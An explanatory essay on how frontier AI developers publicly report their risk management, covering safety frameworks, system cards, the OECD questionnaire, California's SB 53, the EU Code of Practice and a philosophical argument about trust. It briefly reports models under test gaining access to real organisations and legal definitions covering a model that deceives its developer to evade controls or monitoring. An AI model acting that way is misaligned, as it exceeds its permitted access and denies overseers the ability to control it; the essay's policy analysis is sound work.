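# Public reporting of risk management by developers of advanced generative AI, and its role in public trust

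## What developers do about risk and how they came to report it

Public reporting of AI risk management means publishing what a company has done about the dangers of its own AI models. Developers of advanced generative AI, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google, test their models for dangerous abilities, put safeguards around them, watch for misuse and deal with whatever goes wrong. Outsiders see very little of this work unless the company describes it. Since 2023 governments have pressed developers to publish such descriptions, at first through voluntary promises and more recently through law. Supporters argue that people who bear the risks cannot sensibly trust a company without evidence of how it behaves. Critics answer that a good regulator could read the evidence on everyone's behalf, that disclosure may not increase trust, and that some of the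 information is unsafe to publish.

### Developers, models and actions

A developer is an organisation that trains an advanced generative AI model and decides how to test, use and release it. A bank that builds a customer-service assistant on someone else's model is a deployer. The difference matters for reporting because the bank usually knows little about how the model behaved in testing.

Advanced generative AI means the most capable general-purpose models that produce text, code or images, or take actions such as running a program or sending an email. Laws often call them frontier models. Governments define the category slightly differently. The Government of Canada's *Frequently asked questions for the Voluntary Code of Conduct* gives ChatGPT, Midjourney, Bard and Llama as examples and leaves out low-risk tools such as grammar correctors. Other definitions compare a model with the best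 ones available at the time, so a model that qualifies one year can fall short the next.

A risk-management action is anything a developer does to find, measure, reduce, monitor or respond to a risk from its models. To find risks, developers use red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make a model behave harmfully. To measure them, developers ask more exact questions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, requires staff to judge whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon. To reduce that risk, Anthropic runs classifiers, smaller models that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. Monitoring can be slower and more thorough, as in a design Anthropic (2026) describes, where a cheap model scans past exchanges and passes anything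 suspicious to a stronger one. In response to risk, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026 while it tightened security around its research systems.

### The main documents

Developers describe these actions in several kinds of document, and a reader learns something different from each.

A safety framework contains a developer's published rules for assessing severe risks and deciding on safeguards. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and version 3.4 took effect in July 2026. The core of that version is a table that lists, for each dangerous ability, the protections Anthropic plans and the stronger ones it recommends for the whole industry. Earlier versions did not separate the two. Anthropic had promised to reduce its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It withdrew that promise in the February 2026 rewrite, arguing that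 if a careful company stops alone, careless ones may set the pace. Anyone who compares the versions can see the change and the reason given. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Frameworks can fall behind the technology. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 because most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still hypothetical.

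Developers publish a system card with a particular model. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, defines system and model cards as structured documents on a model's capabilities, limitations, training data and safety. Readers can learn from a card what the developer tested before release and what it found. However, the card only describes the model around the time of release, and the model may stay in use long afterwards.

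Periodic risk reports fill part of that gap. Anthropic now commits to publishing one every three to six months, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic promises to explain in each report how its models' abilities, the ways people might misuse them and the safeguards in force combine into an overall level of risk, and whether the benefits justify that risk. It publishes the reports online with some redactions and aims to have outside experts review them. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes one such report, 186 pages long, which Anthropic cited in August 2026 when it argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models.

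Some developers publish incident reports, which describe what went wrong and what the developer did next. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for the company's August pause: an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that a forthcoming model might reach the level of hacking ability OpenAI labels "Critical". OpenAI said it had hardened its research systems, attacked them to look for weaknesses, extended its monitoring and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which models under test gained access to real organisations.

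### What counts as a report of actions

The argument for public reporting mainly concerns accounts of actions taken, in the basic form "we tested for this, found that, and changed this". Anthropic gave a good small example in October 2024, when it reviewed its first year under its own policy. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some of its tests had also left out basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability, so the results might have understated the danger. Anthropic judged the added risk minimal, began to track the missing techniques, and extended the interval between tests to six months. Readers may disagree about whether the longer interval was a sensible remedy or just a convenient one, but they have a definite event to judge and a later report to compare it with.

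A statement of principles gives readers much less to check. A company that declares its respect for human rights and fairness has told readers what it values, but almost nothing it does later could show the statement to be false. Technical explanations have a different limitation. A reader can learn exactly how a classifier scores a model's answer as the model writes it, and still not know whether the developer uses the classifier or how often it fails.

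One document often mixes all of these. Alongside its 2024 review, Anthropic published a detailed plan for four layers of safeguards, from access controls to rapid repair of newly discovered loopholes. It labelled the descriptions non-binding and wrote them largely in the future tense, but a hurried reader could easily mistake them for a list of protections already in place. Safety frameworks tend to use the future tense because they are meant to set rules in advance, so evidence that a developer followed its rules has to come from system cards, risk reports and incident reports.

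### The voluntary promises, 2023 to 2024

Developers published some of this material on their own initiative, but governments gave the practice its common vocabulary. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The sixth commitment in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* was to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The reports would cover every significant new public release and include safety evaluations, the results of adversarial testing and a discussion of effects such as bias. Companies would publish tests for dangerous capabilities only to the extent that this was "responsible".

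*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) identifies two features of the commitments that limited their effect. First, the July version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. The September version applied instead to models more powerful than the signatory's own best, which brought in companies some way behind the leaders. Second, the White House set up no mechanism to monitor compliance, and the companies had agreed to publish evidence only under the sixth commitment. A signatory could therefore protect its models from theft as promised without the public being able to verify it.

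The White House text was mostly about the model. Under the September 2023 code from the Government of Canada (2023), developers of publicly available systems would also publish the "measures taken to identify and mitigate risks". The code's stated aim was for developers to publish enough that buyers could make informed choices and experts could judge whether the risks had been dealt with properly. That is a demanding standard, because experts cannot evaluate a safeguard if they know only that it exists. Developers would also keep a database of incidents, but the code does not commit them to publishing it.

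The Canadian code was weak because OpenAI, Midjourney, Google and Meta, which made the four systems that officials gave as examples, did not sign it. The government lists 46 signatories, including Cohere, IBM, a bank and an organisation for blind people. Officials had also meant the code to be a temporary measure until a planned AI law took effect, but that bill died when Parliament was prorogued before the 2025 election, as the law firm MLT Aikins recounts in *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada*.

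In late 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies, adopted its own code, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The third of its eleven actions repeats the White House wording on capabilities and limitations almost word for word, but the drafters added risks to human rights to the list of what reports should cover and called for developers to keep reports up to date. The fourth action is to share information about incidents, mostly among companies, governments and researchers, and the fifth is for developers to "disclose" their risk-management policies.

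In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, developers came closest to promising to report what they actually did about risk. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Zhipu.ai of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, and each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of their risk assessments, thresholds and safeguards, as reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Ben Garfinkel, director of GovAI, said at the announcement that he expected this to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

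The Seoul promise has two exceptions. A company may withhold information if publishing it "would increase risk", or if it would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". It should then give the fuller account to "trusted actors", such as its home government. It is unclear whether the proportionality test covers both exceptions or only the commercial one. If it covers only the commercial one, a company may withhold information whenever publishing it would increase risk, however slightly. The drafters also did not name anyone other than the company to decide when an exception applies.

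The four texts also differ in who the information is for. The White House document covers what users should understand. Canada's text refers to consumers and experts, the G7's to deployers and users, and the Seoul text to "external actors, including governments". None of them sets out what information should go to people who never use a model but can still suffer from a cyberattack or fraud that someone commits with its help.

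### The OECD's reporting framework

Of the four, only the Hiroshima code gained a standing system for collecting and publishing reports. The G7 asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, to design a questionnaire, which the OECD tested in summer 2024 and launched in February 2025. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes 39 questions in seven sections, covering topics from how an organisation identifies risks to how it labels AI-generated content.

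An organisation answers every question, attests that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge, and renews the report each year. The OECD publishes the whole submission online. Under the rules in *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that no answer is missing and that the links work, but they "will not assess or verify the substance". The OECD may remove an organisation from its list if its report proves false or it acts contrary to the report, but someone else would normally have to discover the falsehood first.

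OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* counts 25 reports from the first round. Bogen and colleagues studied the 24 available in late November 2025, of which nine came from Japan and seven from the United States. The respondents included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as telephone companies, consultancies and a preparatory school in South Korea. The page counts that Bogen and colleagues list show how differently organisations interpreted the task. Microsoft submitted 60 pages, OpenAI 30, Google 28, the school 14 and Anthropic 10. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, one wrote mainly about specific models, and the rest combined the two.

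Few of the answers fully reported what respondents had done. Most respondents did not separate measures already in place from those they were planning or piloting, and they described red-teaming programmes without giving results. Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions, many of which took the form "Does your organization do X?" and so encouraged respondents to answer yes and give a general description. The companies under the heaviest public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than others and instead referred readers to their own websites, which can change after the report is filed.

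The OECD's own analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (September 2025), covered 20 submissions. The OECD noted in a summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, that large technology firms had more advanced methods and paid more attention to society-wide risks. Firms that sell to consumers tended to publish system cards, while those that sell to other businesses shared information mainly through contracts, which the public cannot see. Contact with academics and governments was common, but contact with civil society was less developed. Several respondents found the exercise useful internally because legal, technical and executive staff had to agree on who was responsible for what.

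Respondents strongly opposed any ranking of the reports, saying it could penalise honesty. This worry is reasonable because a company that admits a weakness might score below one that stays vague. But Bogen and colleagues observe that companies may also resist comparison because it would show how far behind they are, and that a company with better practices gains little from reporting if outsiders cannot tell that its practices are better.

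Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026. OECD (2026) announced a simpler structure, separate tracks for model developers, application developers and deployers, and coverage of agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own. The separate tracks should make it easier to compare similar organisations. The main aim, however, was to attract more organisations, including smaller ones, and the announced changes did not include any check on whether the answers were true. More than 50 organisations pledged to report, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. Google and Anthropic, which had both reported in the first round, were not on the list published the next day. The OECD set a deadline of 1 September 2026 for reports to be included in its next analysis.

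## What the law sends to the public and what it sends to regulators

The OECD's questionnaire is voluntary, but California and the European Union have made some reporting compulsory for the largest developers, and New York and Illinois will do the same in January 2027. All four divide the information between public reports and confidential reports, which go only to a regulator or another chosen recipient. California relies mostly on public reports. The EU's regulator receives far more detail than California's officials do, but the EU guarantees the public much less information than California does.

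### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. In its opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), legislators wrote that public trust in AI would "significantly benefit from access to information" about the most advanced models. They also wrote that incident reports and some risk assessments might contain information that could threaten public safety if disclosed. They tried to act on both beliefs in the law's reporting rules.

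The Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer". The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Biased hiring advice and everyday fraud fall outside the definition, however common they become,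 because no single case comes near those totals.

Large developers must publish a safety framework on their websites and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what safeguards follow, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages the risks of using a model internally. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. A company that breaks its own framework violates the Act. However, the company writes the framework itself, and a vague framework is easier to comply with than a strict one.

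A developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller frontier developers have to provide little more than basic product information, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses, restrictions and a way for people to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their framework. Developers can meet the requirement by publishing a system card that contains this information.

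Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years, but the Act does not require them to send it to the state. The Act also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, except for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. This rule gives readers some reason to believe a public report that nobody has checked.

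The confidential reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. A developer may use a model internally long before releasing it, and large developers must send the Office a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from that use. They do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate to the Office. The public can therefore read how a company says it handles the risks of internal use, but not what its assessments found. A bill analysis from the California Legislature lists late amendments that removed these assessments from the public disclosures and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. An earlier draft, described in a committee analysis from the California State Assembly, also included yearly third-party audits from 2030, which the final Act lacks.

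Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use.

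The definition of an incident is narrow. Three of its four categories require actual harm: injury or death after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), injury or death after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

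The Act exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests. From January 2027, the Office must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The Act does not expressly require the Office to publish this report, but its exemption from records requests does not cover it. A reader might learn, for example, that developers reported four incidents in a year, but not which companies were involved.

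The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. It applies only to large developers, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but the Act sets no fine for failing to do so.

### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Systemic risk is also broader than catastrophic risk, since it includes risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Providers (the EU's word for developers) of these models can show that they comply by following a voluntary code. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted the code's safety chapter for the European Commission (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). In a statement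 reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs said they wrote the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers and warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years.

A company that signs the Code must give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, an unredacted copy of its safety framework within five business days of approving it. By the time it puts a model on the market, it must also supply a Model Report, again without redactions unless national security law requires them. The AI Office may allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim version.

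The Model Report is much more detailed than anything SB 53 requires. It has to contain:

- a detailed argument that the model's risks are acceptable, including safety margins and the conditions under which the argument would fail
- all test results relevant to understanding those risks, and how the company ran and scored the tests
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
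- every safety measure in place and its limitations
- any available reports from independent evaluators

The random samples are especially useful to regulators because they let officials read what the model wrote and judge whether the company's summary of it was fair, without relying on examples the company picked. Companies must also update the report when new evidence seriously weakens their argument, and in most cases at least every six months for their most capable models.

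The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. A company has two days to send a first report if its model's involvement led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. These periods start when the company learns of its model's involvement. After the first report, the company sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

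A single paragraph, Measure 10.2, determines what the public receives. Companies will publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. A Model Report summary must still include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. A company need not publish one for a model that qualifies as at least as safe as an existing reference model. Measure 10.2 sets no deadline and does not specify who decides whether publication is "necessary", so in practice the company makes the first judgment. It treats publication as a way to reduce risk and does not mention whether people who bear a risk might be owed an account of it.

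The European Union's *Article 78 Confidentiality* (2024) requires officials who receive the full documents to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, so they cannot freely pass the documents on.

Regulators have strong powers to find out more. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand documents, gain access to models, require corrective measures and fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can extend to the model's weights and to everything the company's employees can see. The Commission can also tell the company to switch off logs that would show what officials were testing. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market before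 opening formal proceedings if the evidence suggests an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. One set, on safety, security and independent evaluation, went to companies the Commission did not name, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published the training data summaries the AI Act separately requires. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Uuk also describes an open letter in which campaign groups and researchers complain that the most demanding duties still rely on providers' own declarations, and ask the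 EU to build the capacity to check them. The Commission already has broad legal power to inspect models, so their complaint is mainly about whether it has the staff and expertise to use that power.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely resembles SB 53 as amended. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, it applies to models above 10²⁶ operations that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The amendments added the $500 million revenue test and created an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to National Law Review. Developers will have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to the governor's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's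 *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A company that investigates slowly may therefore report an incident much more than 72 hours after it happens.

The Illinois governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. The law will require developers to publish transparency reports and to send state officials assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of critical safety incidents (DLA Piper, 2026). Those officials are at the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general's office, which share oversight and enforcement (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). The law takes effect in January 2027, but large developers' duties to publish a framework and undergo audits start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*,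 2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

The yearly audit is new in American law. An independent third party will examine whether a large developer has complied with the law's safety framework requirements and write a report with recommendations. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that the results will be public. If so, residents will for the first time be able to read an independent account of whether a company did what it promised. However, the auditor assesses compliance, so a developer with weak rules could receive a good report by following them.

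The states may have settled on similar laws because the laws require little that leading companies had not already begun to do. The think tank CSIS found in *Toward a Federal Framework* that the most ambitious state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed.

### Congress

In mid-September 2026, CNA, a Singapore news outlet, reported that no US federal law generally required developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm. One bill before Congress would make companies report behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. A Senate proposal would make companies show that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm, and let the commerce secretary ask for the evidence. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next Congress, where Democrats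 will control both chambers.

In the meantime, general laws require publicly traded companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. They also let the Federal Trade Commission pursue companies that misrepresent how safe their products are, but they don't cover an alarming test result that a company keeps to itself. The Trump administration wants a federal law that would override state rules, and under its own terms SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. A weak federal law could therefore leave Californians with less information than they have now.

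### Who receives what

The table sets out the main reports under each regime. "Summary, if necessary" refers to the condition in Measure 10.2.

| Item | Public | Regulator | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: safety framework | Full text, less redactions | No separate copy | Changes within 30 days |
| California: transparency report | Summaries of assessments and results | No separate copy | By release |
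| California: risk from internal use | Nothing | Summary | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule |
| California: incidents | No individual reports | Each incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| New York | Framework | Incident reports | From 2027; incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | Transparency reports, framework, audit results | Incident reports, risk assessments | From 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
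| EU Code: safety framework | Summary, if necessary | Full text | To regulator within five business days |
| EU Code: Model Report | Summary, if necessary | Full report | To regulator by release |
| EU Code: serious incidents | No duty to publish | First, interim and final reports | First report in 2 to 15 days |

### An invented case

Suppose that in mid-2028 a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue is testing a model above both thresholds. The company has signed the EU Code, and the laws have not changed from today's. Its testers find that the model can guide someone with basic laboratory training through steps in making a dangerous pathogen that normally require an expert. The company adds a classifier to block such conversations and tests again. The classifier stops 98 of every 100 attempts. Managers judge the remaining risk acceptable and release the model in the United States and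 Europe.

A resident of California can read the company's framework, which should explain what level of biological ability calls for extra safeguards. On release day she can also read a summary of the risk assessment and its results. If the summary is candid, she will learn that the unprotected model was dangerous and that the company added a classifier that works most of the time. But the Act does not specify whether the summary must describe the model before or after the safeguard is added. The company might write only that the released model, with its protections, stays below the framework's threshold. That would be lawful unless the omission made the statement materially misleading, which a court would have to decide. The company could also redact the 98% figure on public safety grounds, as long as it described the kind of information it removed.

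An official at the Office of Emergency Services may learn no more than she does. The discovery is not a critical safety incident, because nobody suffered harm and the model did not deceive anyone, so the 15-day deadline does not apply. If the company had already been using the model internally, it might mention the biological finding in its quarterly summary. Otherwise the official has to rely on the company's website, as the public does. New York's incident rules probably produce the same result, since that law follows California's closely. In Illinois, an auditor would later check whether the company had followed its own framework when it decided that 98% was good enough.

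The AI Office in Brussels would learn far more. The Model Report must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities, so the company cannot leave out the original finding. Officials would also see the test scores, samples of the model's answers, the classifier's known weaknesses and the reasoning behind the decision to release. They could ask for more samples or test the model themselves. A resident of Lyon would be sure of a European summary only if publication were "necessary". She might learn more from the transparency report that California requires the company to publish online than from anything published under EU law.

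Suppose that three months after release someone gets past the classifier, makes a small amount of toxin and seriously injures two people. Under the EU Code, the company must send a first report within 15 days of learning that its model was involved. The duty is less certain in California because it depends on whether two injuries count as harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines by the prospect of more than 50 casualties. Neither regime requires the company to tell the public. A poisoning would probably make the news anyway, but reporters might not find out that an AI model was involved.

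### What each recipient can do with a report

The AI Office can demand missing documents, question a company's reasoning, inspect the model and impose a fine, even if nobody outside the Commission is interested in the problem. California's officials have much less power. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can receive, review and pass on reports, but the Act does not let it order new tests or delay a release. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty.

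Members of the public have none of these powers. They can read a report, compare it with a competitor's, criticise it in public, and vote for candidates who want stricter rules. Customers can also refuse to buy the product, but people who never use the model do not have that option. According to IRMI, the RAISE Act gives individuals no right to sue. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the AI Office's complaints tool does not cover breaches of general-purpose model providers' duties. Companies that build on someone else's model can complain about such breaches, and insiders can use an anonymous whistleblowing channel. Californians can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, which must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public.

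The resident in the invented case could still write to the company, because SB 53 requires every transparency report to include a way for people to contact it. She could ask why the company settled for a safeguard that fails twice in every hundred attempts, if it had published that figure, but the Act does not require a reply.

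## Trust, trustworthiness and the argument for public reporting

California's legislators justified SB 53 partly on the grounds that access to information would benefit public trust in AI. Whether that is a good reason to make companies publish depends on what trust is and whether people are always better off with more of it.

### What trust is

In her 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*, the philosopher Annette Baier described trust as accepted vulnerability. To trust someone is to give them the chance to do harm, through ill will or indifference, without expecting them to do it. Parents accept this risk when they leave a child with a babysitter.

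Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance. In her example, the neighbours of the philosopher Immanuel Kant relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had overslept one day, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them, because he had never agreed to keep time for them. Similarly, people might rely on a developer to guard its models because a theft would be expensive, without supposing that the developer cares about their welfare.

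Someone who trusts also gives up constant supervision. Parents who watched the babysitter on camera all evening would not be trusting her. But *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?*, an article on medical ethics, argues that the person who trusts must be able to learn what the other party did and why. On this view, people can trust a developer without watching it, but not if it would refuse to explain its actions.

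*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Management researchers widely use this definition. The paper also names three qualities that lead people to trust. Ability is skill at the task in question, benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it, and integrity is keeping to principles which that person finds acceptable. A developer can be strong in one and weak in another. For example, its engineers might be very good at securing a model while its managers think mainly about paying customers. A person who never uses the model would then have reason to doubt the developer's benevolence towards her.

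Confidence in a product is different from trust in its developer. *Future pHealth Ecosystem*, a paper on privacy and trust in digital health, separates trust in an organisation from trust in a technology. Someone who has seen ChatGPT summarise fifty contracts correctly may be confident that it will do so again, but have no idea whether OpenAI would admit that its models had been stolen. Trusting a developer means being willing to depend on it where its failure could hurt you, and accurate summaries are weak evidence of whether you should.

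Trustworthiness is whatever would make a developer deserve such trust. At a business briefing, published as O'Neill and Bardrick's *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (2017), the philosopher Onora O'Neill proposed three standards for judging it: honesty in claims and commitments, competence at the relevant tasks, and reliability in both. *'You have to put a lot of trust in me'*, a study of mental health apps that draws on her work, shows why the task matters with the example of a doctor whom patients can trust to give an injection but not to repair a car. Similarly, a developer might deserve trust to keep hackers out but not to publish bad news.

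### Well-placed trust

O'Neill's main claim is that the aim should be well-placed trust and mistrust, which means trusting only those who deserve it, rather than simply more trust. Her standard example is Bernie Madoff, who took billions of dollars from hundreds of investors and got away with it for almost two decades because they trusted him too much. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she pointed out that mistrust can be misplaced too, as when some parents refused the MMR vaccine because they wrongly thought it riskier than measles.

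Opinion polls are little help in deciding whom to trust. O'Neill cited a 2007 survey in which 90% of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. Such figures record attitudes to whole professions, but a patient deciding whether to trust a doctor needs evidence about that doctor. The popularity of a product proves equally little, and O'Neill rejected the advertiser's claim that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong.

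She also doubted that transparency supplies the evidence, because on its own it only puts content in the public domain. Communication requires an audience that can follow and judge the content. O'Neill's example is the medical consent form. A hospital protects itself from liability by giving the patient every detail and collecting a signature, but the patient may understand almost none of it. She thought doctors might earn more trust with a simplified, honest account, although that would not meet the official standard. Similarly, a developer's long risk report, such as the 186-page one that Anthropic cited in August 2026, can be entirely honest and still leave most people uninformed.

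### Four tests for a report

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, met a similar problem when it studied how scientists should share data. Geoffrey Boulton, who chaired the study, said in the Royal Society's *Exploiting data revolution is key to scientific and economic progress* that evidence must be accessible, intelligible, assessable and usable. Applied to a developer's report, the tests are:

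- accessible: the people concerned can find the report and open it
- intelligible: they can understand it
- usable: they can do something with it, such as compare two companies or ask a pointed question
- assessable: they, or someone acting for them, can judge whether it is true

The last test in the Royal Society's (2014) advice on scientific data includes whether readers can judge the competence of the people who produced the data. This is close to O'Neill's idea of judging trustworthiness, since a reader of a safety report wants to know about the company as well as the model.

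Collins (2012), a member of the study group, wrote in *An intelligently open enterprise* that large-scale disclosure usually cannot meet all four tests, and that preparing data properly costs between 1% and 10% of research funding. The tests can also conflict. O'Neill noted that school league tables are easy to understand only because their compilers assume that a good mark in one subject is worth the same as a good mark in any other. A developer that summarised its risks as a single green or amber rating would have the same problem. O'Neill did not accept the solution of giving experts the evidence and everyone else the publicity, or "audit for the professionals, PR for the punters". A short summary that links each claim to its evidence seems a better compromise.

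### The argument

With these definitions, the case for public reporting runs as follows.

1. People who face serious risks that they can neither inspect nor easily avoid have a claim to evidence on whether to trust those who create the risks.
2. That evidence includes what the developer does about the risks, and the developer holds it.
3. Reports that go only to regulators do not give these people the evidence.
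4. Published reports can.

Therefore, developers should publish reports of their risk-management actions.

The qualifications in premise 1 matter because people can't always inspect or avoid what they distrust. Someone who distrusts a kettle can look inside it or buy another one, but a patient whose hospital loses its records in an AI-assisted cyberattack had no such choice, and may never have heard of the developer. Although she cannot avoid exposure, she can still decide whether to accept it or to take precautions and press for stricter rules. *Reconsidering Inducing Immunity?*, a paper on vaccination policy, gives another reason for the premise, drawn from the philosopher Karen Jones: a trustworthy party treats the fact that people are counting on it as a compelling reason to act as they expect, and so has reason to listen to their concerns.

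An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. This one is valid if "claim" has its ordinary moral meaning. When a person has a claim to something, whoever holds it ought to provide it, unless there is a stronger reason not to. Under premise 2, the developer holds the evidence. If confidential reports do not get that evidence to the people who have a claim to it and published reports can, the developer has to publish to meet this obligation. It could instead answer each person privately, but if recipients were free to share the answers, this would amount to slow publication.

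A strong enough reason can still outweigh the claim in the conclusion. If one detail of a safeguard would help an attacker, that may be reason enough to withhold the detail, but it does not justify withholding the rest. Anyone who rejects the conclusion altogether has to reject a premise or find a reason that outweighs the whole claim. People who would leave the matter to a good regulator usually deny premise 3, because they think a competent official's verdict is itself evidence. People who expect publicity to make reports evasive doubt premise 4.

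The argument for public reporting establishes that the public is entitled to evidence, which is less than accountability. The political scientist Mark Bovens, quoted in *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence*, defines accountability as a relationship in which someone must justify their conduct to a forum. The forum can question and judge them, and they may then face consequences. Readers can question a published report, but the company does not have to answer them.

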